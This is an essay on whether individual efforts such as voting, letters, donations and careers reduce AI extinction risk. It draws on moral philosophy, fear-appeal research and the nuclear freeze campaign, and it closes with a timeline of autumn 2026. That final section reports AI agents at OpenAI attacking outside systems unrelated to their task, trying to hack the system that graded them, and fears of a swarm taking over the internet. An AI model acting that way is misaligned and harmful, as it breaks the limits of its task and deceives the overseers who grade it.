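In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) gives a counterexample to Kagan's reasoning. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, buying one T-shirt should lead Richard to print about one more on average. But the expected effect is almost zero, because his sales never come near 18,000.

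Budolfson is right that the expected effect of one act can be far smaller than the average effect of everyone's acts. Small efforts can still be worthwhile, but their value depends on how close the situation is to a threshold where one more act would change the outcome, and a person has to find that out. For example, a letter to a politician about an AI bill may do much more if the politician is wavering than if they made up their mind years ago.

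### Helping without making the difference

Kagan admits that his calculation doesn't work where there is no threshold and each act has only an imperceptible effect. The philosopher Julia Nefsky develops this objection in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), arguing that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance so small that it is practically zero.

Nefsky's solution is to drop an assumption that most people in the dispute share, that an act can help bring about a result only if the result might have been different without it. Her example is someone voting for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. This voter probably isn't imagining an election decided by her ballot. She thinks her vote makes small but real progress towards getting Clinton elected, and Nefsky believes she is right. Nefsky accepts that some contributions are superfluous and don't help,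 and much of her work tries to distinguish these from the ones that do, without asking which ones made a difference.

The resulting duty is what Kant called an imperfect duty, which people must fulfil enough of the time but not at every opportunity. Nefsky therefore agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a drive on one Sunday isn't wrong, but she thinks a person who never forgoes such a drive is failing in a duty. Under a similar duty concerning AI, a citizen would have to do something over the years, but no single letter or march would be compulsory.

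*What is the point of helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives bad results in some cases, and that any reason we have to act when we can't make a difference must be different from the one she gives. Her account is also hard to use for setting priorities. Someone with one free evening a month can't choose between writing letters and training for a new job just by knowing that both would help.

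In 1984, Parfit described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes a difference to whether the man dies, but Parfit said both act wrongly because together they kill him. Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

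### What a vote is worth

Elections are a good test of whether one person's action can make a difference because statisticians can estimate the chance that one vote decides the result. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls to estimate this chance a week before the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need the state to win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. They estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and that voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had a chance of about 1 in 10 million.

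Now suppose that a win for the better candidate is worth an average of b to each of 340 million Americans. The expected value of one vote is

340 million × b ÷ 60 million ≈ 5.7 × b.

If b is $100, the vote is worth about $570 to the whole country but less than a thousandth of a cent to the voter. A purely selfish person has no reason to vote for the sake of the result, while someone who counts the benefit to the other 340 million people may have a good one. Parfit had done the same calculation with a chance of 1 in 100 million and a population of 200 million. On those figures, voting is worthwhile if the average benefit is more than half the cost of voting, and he thought one would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that it was.

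The same calculation applies to AI. If one candidate's policies would lower every American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000, that reduction is worth $1,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million, and a vote for that candidate is worth about $5,700.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue in "Voting as a rational choice" that voting can be rational, but only when the stakes are high, forecasters expect a close result, and the voter cares about other people. Gelman (2024) repeats these conditions in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, and he doesn't think voting is rational for everyone.

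The condition about closeness has some neat mathematics behind it, which Gelman credits to Toby Ord. Suppose n people will vote and the underdog has a probability p of winning. The underdog wins in about half of the possible counts, or n/2 of them. If the forecast has a single peak, on the favourite's side, a near-tie is the likeliest of those counts, so its probability must be at least their average:

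p ÷ (n/2) = 2p/n.

By Ord's formula, one vote in an election with 100 million voters has at least a 1 in 200 million chance of being decisive if the underdog has a 25% chance of winning. If the result is a foregone conclusion, the underdog's chance is close to zero, and so is the minimum given by the formula. Gelman expects 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in a presidential election, but puts the chance of a tie there at far less than 1 in 20 million. Ord's formula also applies only to elections with a single count, and American presidential elections have a separate count in each state.

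If both candidates would treat AI the same way, b is zero as far as AI is concerned. The expected value of a vote also shrinks if the voter may have picked the wrong candidate. Someone who is 60% sure they chose the better candidate has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, so the $5,700 falls by four-fifths, to about $1,100. Someone who reads enough to become 80% sure triples that figure. Freiman is right that an informed vote takes work, but the work may be well worth it in a close election with high stakes.

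In *The Paradox of Voting*, Aaron Steelman recommends volunteering or visiting family instead of voting, because a vote will almost certainly not affect anyone's well-being. This is sensible advice in a safe state, but in a close one it ignores the small chance that a vote will have a very large effect.

### Letters, donations and careers

Pollsters can tell a close election from a hopeless one, but no such forecast exists for a letter to a politician. A law that cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. If one letter makes the law one in a billion more likely to pass, the letter is worth $3,400, an excellent return on fifteen minutes of work. If the figure is one in a trillion, it is worth $3.40. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which figure is right. Gelman makes a similar complaint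 about people who treat all tiny probabilities as the same. The difference between one in a million and one in a billion is large when multiplied by a country's population.

The effect of a donation is easier to estimate. Suppose a charity hires another safety researcher for a year each time it raises $100,000. A $100 gift has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a salary, so on average it buys a thousandth of a year's research, or a little under two hours. But if a large funder would have filled the gap anyway, the gift only saves that funder $100, and its value depends on what the funder does with the money. This could easily happen in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provided most of the funding that Manifund listed for 2025.

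80,000 Hours says in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* that a person's career is their best opportunity to reduce the risk. The group wants people to work in a range of areas, including government policy, technical research, computer security, writing, management and elected office. It suggests that newcomers spend 20 to 200 hours learning about AI and talking to people in the field before they apply for jobs, though most people early in their careers will first need one to three years to build skills. It thinks most people who read the page should seriously consider dropping what they are doing, but accepts that some have good reasons not to, such as being unable to make a large change, being much better suited to another problem, or finding the arguments unconvincing.

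80,000 Hours says it has helped more than 1,000 people make such a career change. The figure doesn't show how much safer anyone is as a result, or how many of these people would have changed careers anyway.

A person who takes a safety job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken is like the fifth rescuer in Parfit's miners example, and might do more good elsewhere. A recruit's contribution is how much more they achieve in the job than the next applicant would have, plus whatever that applicant does instead. This contribution could be large if, as 80,000 Hours believes, a shortage of experienced people is holding back many projects.

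### Eight million lives

In October 2026, Gowers wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the expected number is about 800,000.

The calculation covers mathematicians as a group. If 1,000 of them joined in, crediting each with saving 8,000 lives would be the error Parfit warned about. The first few might make most of the progress, with the thousandth adding almost nothing, or the work might be useless until a large team existed. The 0.1% reduction is also an assumption. Gowers argues only that a reduction of that size would be worth having, and says he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

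Tsimerman left mathematical research partly because he saw little future in the kind he liked doing, so he gave up less than it might seem. Someone who loves their work and is good at it would sacrifice more for the same expected benefit.

Gowers admitted that he avoided the subject for fear of the duties it might bring. The belief that one person can't make a difference is comfortable because it removes a duty that might be demanding. It may still be true, but its comfort is a reason to check the arithmetic before relying on it. Gowers had put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the same way. When he opened it, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected.

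### Work in place of worry

If some efforts do have a worthwhile expected value, a worried person might do better to work on the problem than to keep worrying. 80,000 Hours offers practical help with this, including job listings and free careers advice. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, is more hesitant in *Call to Vigilance*. He wrote it in about 2021 to close a series arguing that this century could be the most important in history.

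Karnofsky felt unable to end the series with the usual call to action, because it was too unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He asks readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He suggests they take whatever actions are clearly good, and otherwise prepare to be useful later by learning about AI and policy, meeting others who work on the subject, and moving their careers closer to it when they get the chance. They could also fill in a form right away so that employers looking for their skills could find them. He doesn't promise that any of this will bring calm, and describes his own mood as a mix of "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance".

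Preparing for later makes sense only if there is enough time. At the time, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. People inside the leading companies now talk about extinction within a decade, so someone who shares their view has less reason to spend years getting ready.

His warning about harm is still a good one. An extra researcher at an AI company may make its models safer, or may help it build more powerful ones sooner. 80,000 Hours tells readers to consider jobs at the leading AI companies, but says the impact varies enormously and is sometimes negative, and that people should probably avoid certain roles. The same arithmetic applies as for a voter who may have picked the wrong candidate. If a job is as likely to do harm as good, and the possible harm is as large as the possible good, its expected value is zero however hard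 the person works. A worried person in a hurry to feel useful is less likely to notice this.

### People in unusual positions

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken reflected light for missile launches. Petrov was covering for a colleague that night.

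The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong, since Russia has said that its forces would not have retaliated without confirmation from other sources. But if reporting an attack would have raised the chance of nuclear war by only 1%, and the war would have killed 100 million people, his decision saved a million lives in expectation. He had this influence because it was his job to report an attack. Most other Soviet citizens could not have changed the odds, however much they worried.

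AI company staff are in a position more like his. Wiblin estimates that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, so each makes up a much larger share of the effort than one voter does of an electorate. They can refuse a task, object inside the company, warn outsiders or leave. A company can usually replace a researcher who quits, but outsiders have a harder time finding another source for what that researcher knows. Coxon's warning spread widely partly because he had seen the work from the inside.

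Staff at these companies make their own version of the claim that one person makes no difference when they say that a competitor would build the technology anyway. Either of Parfit's two gunmen could say the same about the other. Few people would accept that as a defence, even though Parfit came to doubt his first explanation of what is wrong with it. A researcher who says that the company is safer with them there has a better argument, because they claim to make a difference. But they and their employer have strong reason to want to believe this, so the researcher should be able to point to a decision that went differently because of them.

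### What would settle it

Most people can't estimate the effect of their own actions because they don't know how much a letter, a donation or a change of job alters what somebody else does. Researchers could measure some of this by arranging for constituents to send extra letters about AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators' offices, then comparing how the two halves later vote. A comparison like this would make ControlAI's claim that its British campaign proved the method works much stronger.

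Researchers could estimate how much a donation adds by following projects that narrowly missed getting a grant. If most of these found the money elsewhere, an extra donation achieves less than it appears to. For careers, researchers could compare people whom a training programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, and see how many of the rejected applicants were working on AI safety five years later anyway. Employers could also say how much worse off they would have been if they had hired their second choice.

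Such studies would replace some of the guesses in these calculations. They might find, for example, that fifty letters change the vote of one legislator in twenty. But they couldn't measure how much the resulting law lowers the chance of extinction, so a citizen deciding whether to write would still have to rely on someone's judgement of that.

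## Whether worry leads people to act

Writing to a politician can have a high expected value, but people may still not do it. People who want the public to be alarmed think fear would lead more people to write. Defenders of the division-of-responsibility argument have to assume that people can judge a danger calmly and still act on it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how frightening messages affect behaviour, mostly in health campaigns, and their results give each side some support.

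### The fear and efficacy model

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the main model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into doing something by describing what will happen if they don't. In Witte's "extended parallel process model", a person who receives such a message makes up to two judgements:

1. How serious is the threat, and could it happen to me? If the threat seems small, the person ignores the message.
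2. If the threat seems large, would the recommended action work, and could I do it? This is the judgement of efficacy.

According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary for health campaigners, people who see a large threat try to control the danger if they believe they can act effectively against it. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead, by distancing themselves emotionally from the risk or denying it. For example, an anti-smoking message that describes the threat but offers no way out is likely to work on non-smokers and fail with smokers, according to The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the model to environmental as well as health risks.

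Witte's model raises a difficulty for the division-of-responsibility argument, which assumes that citizens have almost no control. If Witte is right, a frightened person who accepts that premise may decide that the danger isn't real instead of settling into calm concern.

### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a milder message or none. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores within a group).

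| Type of message | d | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asking for a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asking for repeated actions, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. It means about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, rather than the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

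Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, as Witte's model predicts. But they still worked without one, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. In the 21 samples that compared moderately frightening messages with very frightening ones, the extra fear made no difference.

Researchers disagree about whether fear works without efficacy. *Appeals* (2022), an entry in an encyclopedia of health communication, concludes from the meta-analyses that fear appeals are effective only when people's sense of efficacy is high. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between what a message says and what its readers already believe. A poster about tetanus can leave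 out that the vaccine works because most readers know it. Very few people have a similar belief about what would protect them from AI.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31. The effect was 0.35 when messages said the recommended action worked and 0.18 when they didn't mention this. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without).

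AI campaigns often stress how easy it is to help, but most people already know that they can send an email. They are more likely to doubt that it would achieve anything, so ControlAI's claim that its British campaign worked, if true, is probably the more useful part of its appeal.

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, and nearly half the samples were of people aged 18 to 22. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 for the environment and society, a category with only 11 comparisons. A plausible reason is that quitting smoking mostly benefits the person who quits, while almost all the benefit of cutting one's emissions goes to other people. Safety from AI is also a public good, so the figure for the environment and society may be a better guide to AI than the overall average.

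### Intentions are easier to change than behaviour

Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, and Bigsby and Albarracín did the same for intentions and behaviour. People often fail to do what they intend, so these averages may overstate the effect on behaviour. When Tannenbaum and colleagues separated the outcomes, they found that messages stressing only the severity of a danger changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk changed all three.

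Many researchers never measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that did. In that experiment, people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated if it included a fear appeal.

Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis included a measure of how afraid people felt, so some of the effect of frightening messages may come from anger, disgust or plain information rather than fear. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety experiments, cites psychologists who doubt that emotions cause behaviour directly. They think fear mainly helps people learn from an experience afterwards. A driver who gets a fright while overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again, but people could not learn from extinction in this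 way.

Research on nuclear war is better evidence of what people do when they live with a threat for years, because a few minutes of fear is not the same as worry.

### Nuclear war and climate change

In the early 1980s, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. Most of them did nothing about it. *People's reactions to nuclear war*, a 1987 review by the psychologist Susan Fiske, described this as unsurprising, because most people do little about most political issues. Antinuclear activists seemed to differ from other people in that the issue was more prominent in their minds and they believed political action could work.

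In another questionnaire study of the period, activists also thought nuclear war more likely than non-activists did, reported stronger emotions about it and felt more personally responsible. The researchers measured protest as well as opinion, so this is better evidence than a survey of intentions. But it doesn't show that worry made anyone an activist, because activism could have caused both the worry and the sense of efficacy. People who join a campaign hear a lot about the danger and meet others who think they can win.

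Fuld and Nevin (1988) argued in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War* that people don't act because they feel one person's efforts don't matter. They thought that teaching people about the threat would do little unless it also made them feel they could make a difference. Their analysis was theoretical, but a thesis from the same decade, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, describes some tests. One used *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack that was watched across America in 1983. Seeing it had no detectable effect on attitudes or behaviour, although people who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch.

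The thesis also describes an experiment that compared three ways of encouraging action on arms control. Men who received a frightening message were less likely to act than men who received information alone or a message meant to raise their sense of efficacy. Women who received the frightening message were more likely to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found slightly larger effects in samples with more women, but they found no reversal, so the result for men needs confirmation.

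Greg Diamond and his co-author Bachman analysed surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984, in work described in Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis. They found that "nuclear anxiety" combined two attitudes with different patterns of answers. These were concern, measured mainly by how often students worried about nuclear war, and despair, the expectation of annihilation. If a poll's only question is whether AI will destroy humanity, its results can't separate worried people from despairing ones, though the two groups may behave quite differently.

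*The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of American adults, found more distress among people who thought war more probable, and also among people who thought individual or collective efforts could prevent it. This fits Witte's model, in which people who see no way to reduce a danger push it out of mind. It also suggests that hope and distress can go together. However, the study measured feelings rather than action, and its sample was unusually well educated.

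Research on climate anxiety has a similar weakness. People who feel more anxious about climate change generally report doing more about it, but a survey that measures both at once can't show which came first. Such surveys also rely on people's own accounts of what they do, and recycling or eating less meat is a poor predictor of whether someone would campaign for a treaty.

### An evening at Harvard

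The case for alarm came closest to being tested at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys.

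| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean chance | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it.

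This audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the risk of human extinction and was already far more alarmed than the general public. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was a co-author of the study. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk.

Still, an hour of argument can evidently change what newcomers say they believe. Kestin and Soares didn't find out whether it also changes what they do, because they asked nothing about worry, intentions or actions and didn't contact anyone again. They could have learned something by counting how many people, before going home, signed the book's pledge to march on Washington.

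### Whether extinction is the wrong message

Some campaigners think that talking about extinction will never build a large movement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All four work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, and they want the public to demand regulation that would also reduce existential risk. They recommend building that demand by talking about jobs and children.

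In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged a set of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most groups.

The method is good for ranking messages but can't show that any of them works. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. Picking a message as compelling is also much easier than signing a petition. The focus groups gave a reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

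The claim about death is the weakest of the three. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from that theory and found no support for any of them. Fear appeals that used the word "death" were about as effective as those that didn't, although participants in those experiments weren't told that humanity might go extinct.

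Search data are closer to real behaviour than the message test. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several well-publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide that his family linked to a chatbot. The rise supports their point about concrete harm, but it was a single episode, and it came a year before Coxon and Hubinger made extinction front-page news. It also doesn't address Soares's objection that people who campaign against lesser harms may win measures that do nothing to stop superintelligence.

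### What people tell pollsters

Many people say AI might destroy humanity, but very few do anything visible about it. The online essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) makes this case with four American polls.

| Poll | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, 1,770 adults | October 2025 | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
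| Gallup | March 2026 | 61% worried a great deal about healthcare, the highest of 16 topics, none of which was AI |
| Pew | mid-2026 | 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021 |
| POLITICO and Public First, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity |

SmarterArticles contrasts these figures with a march through London's King's Cross on 28 February 2026. PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, led about 300 people past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. That is about one person for every 30,000 in a city of nine million. PauseAI called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

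The essay makes too much of this contrast when it concludes that people's belief in the risk rose after Coxon's resignation while their behaviour stayed the same. The 53% and the 63% come from different pollsters who asked different questions, and someone who sees a "moderate risk" of a disaster may still think it unlikely. Only 17% in the September poll called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and another 20% called the risk significant. The march took place six months before the resignation and in a different country from the polls, so it can't show how Americans responded. SmarterArticles published the essay on 12 October, barely a month after the news, which left little time for a movement to form.

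Gallup's list is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people can't choose a topic that isn't on it. The unprompted Ipsos index that Robbins cites is better evidence that AI isn't on most people's minds. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and also found that AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

Of the four polls, only Gallup's asked about worry, so the other three can't show that worry fails to produce action.

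### Weak belief or nothing to do

One explanation of the gap is that people don't hold the belief firmly. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity without having considered it before or thinking about it again. Most of the newcomers at Harvard raised their estimates within about an hour, so they can't have held their earlier ones very firmly. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters to rate 18 dangers from AI. The voters thought existential dangers would do more damage than the others but were much less likely to happen, which would be surprising if a majority firmly expected extinction.

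People can also sincerely believe something without feeling anything about it. In the blog post *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, investment writer Wiggins (2026) argues that people judge risks by the emotions they provoke. The word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, but many people think of AI as a helpful tool. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

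The other explanation is that people believe the risk is real but see nothing useful to do about it. Research on nuclear activists suggests this, as does the finding that fear appeals work better when people are told that the recommended action works. It would also explain why people keep using chatbots, which SmarterArticles treats as a puzzle. One customer who stops using ChatGPT loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so even someone who is quite frightened might keep using it. Some people may believe that a mass campaign would succeed but leave it to others, which is the free-rider problem again.

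Weak belief probably accounts for more of the gap at the moment. Few people name AI as an important problem, even though doing so takes no effort and doesn't require feeling able to solve it. Helplessness could still be part of the reason, since in Witte's model people who feel helpless may avoid thinking about a frightening subject. But if they dealt with their fear by denying the danger, they would presumably tell pollsters that AI was safe, and most don't. For people who already take the danger seriously, the bigger obstacle is probably the lack of an obviously effective action, and this could explain more of the gap as their number grows.

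### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could start with people who say AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Before mentioning AI, they would ask each person to name the country's biggest problems. They would then ask each person to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity and to say how often they had worried about it in the past week. They would repeat the questions a month later and count people whose answers barely changed as firm believers.

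The researchers would then divide everyone at random into four groups. One would read evidence that the risk is real, another evidence that letters to politicians work, a third both, and the last neither. Everyone would get the same link for emailing their representative, and the researchers would count the emails sent that week and over the next three months.

| If the main obstacle is | Evidence about the risk | Evidence that letters work |
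|---|---|---|
| weak belief | more emails | little change |
| nothing to do | little change | more emails, mainly from firm believers |

If Witte's model is right, the group that read both should send the most letters. If people who firmly believe in the risk and accept that letters work still don't write, free riding is the more likely reason. The answers about worry would show whether the people who wrote were worried about the risk or just convinced of it.

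Few people in any group would write, so the study would have to be large. If 2% of people would email without encouragement, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4% would require about 1,140 people in each group, or roughly 4,600 in all. The researchers would also need honest evidence that letters work, so somebody would first have to run the experiment on legislators' offices.

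## Whether public concern changes what governments and companies do

The best-studied case of mass concern about a threat to humanity is the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that year, and voters in nine approved it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October.

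Neither government agreed to a freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed the idea throughout, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. But Reagan's policy did change. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In January 1984 he gave a speech asking for better relations, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. It went further than a freeze for the weapons it covered, because it required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

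### Why Reagan changed

Historians disagree about how much credit the antinuclear protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of such movements worldwide, gives them a lot. In April 1982, as the campaign neared its peak, Reagan started saying in public that a nuclear war could not be won, and arms talks opened that June. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election.

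Beth Fischer, a political scientist, doubts that public opinion explains Reagan's turn toward negotiating with the Soviet Union. She thinks he changed course because he came to fear nuclear war. In the autumn of 1983 he attended a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war, and NATO held an exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. He also watched *The Day After*, almost six weeks before about 100 million other Americans saw it. He wrote in his diary that the film "left me greatly depressed", and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was as consistent with building more missiles as with negotiating. The film had no detectable effect on the attitudes of the viewers researchers studied, but it may have affected Reagan.

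Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, gives most of the credit to Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. Gorbachev had refused to agree on the missiles unless Reagan also limited his planned missile defence system. He dropped that condition in February 1987, which made the treaty possible. Reagan's admirers say he always meant to negotiate once a military build-up had strengthened his position. They can point out that he offered to give up this class of missiles in November 1981, before the freeze campaign peaked.

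These accounts explain different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. The freeze campaign had faded by 1987, and the treaty would not have happened without Gorbachev's concessions. Public pressure explains the early talks and the softer language better than it explains the treaty, though the softer language did not require Reagan to give up any weapons. McFarlane's testimony is good evidence for the influence of public pressure because he had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters.

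Even very large movements could fail to get what they asked for. In the Netherlands, 3.75 million people, a quarter of the population, signed a petition against accepting American cruise missiles. By the time the campaigners presented it, the government had already agreed to take the missiles under pressure from NATO. The missiles never arrived because the 1987 treaty banned them first.

### Agreement and priority

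The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied 357 shifts in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy afterwards moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases, moved in the opposite direction in 78, and didn't change in most of the rest. When policy did change, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't prove that opinion caused the change, since a war or a recession can move voters and politicians together.

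Martin Gilens and Page later examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the average citizen's wishes had almost no effect of their own once the analysis accounted for what affluent people and organised interests wanted. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. That offers little reassurance on AI, because some of the world's richest companies may want something different from the public.

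Paul Burstein's 2003 review of the research found that opinion usually does affect policy, and that it has more effect on issues people consider important. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, of whom 70% favour strict AI laws and 30% oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a politician who sides with the majority gains

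300,000 × 70% × 1% = 2,100 votes

and loses

300,000 × 30% × 5% = 4,500 votes.

The politician loses 2,400 votes by siding with the majority. Persuading the remaining opponents would barely help, because most of them don't base their vote on the issue either. But if the share of supporters who do rises from 1% to just over 2%, the majority position becomes the safe one.

In 2013, for example, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on gun buyers, yet a bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Support for the nuclear freeze had the same weakness in 1984, when millions of people who favoured it voted for Reagan. Wiblin thinks this weakness also explains why politicians have done so little about AI, and his explanation fits the finding that few people name AI when pollsters ask about their country's problems.

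### The autumn of 2026

The order of events that autumn makes it hard to tell who was responding to whom.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI agents at OpenAI attack outside computer systems |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar call for a ban on superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower AI development, and three rivals agree |
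| 13–15 September | POLITICO's pollsters find that most Americans see at least a moderate risk |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 November | Prime Minister Burnham calls for humans to keep control of AI |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense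 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step is limited without the third, because Amodei doesn't want to slow down by more than America's lead over China.

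According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Other executives did not endorse it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to ensure its own safety, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

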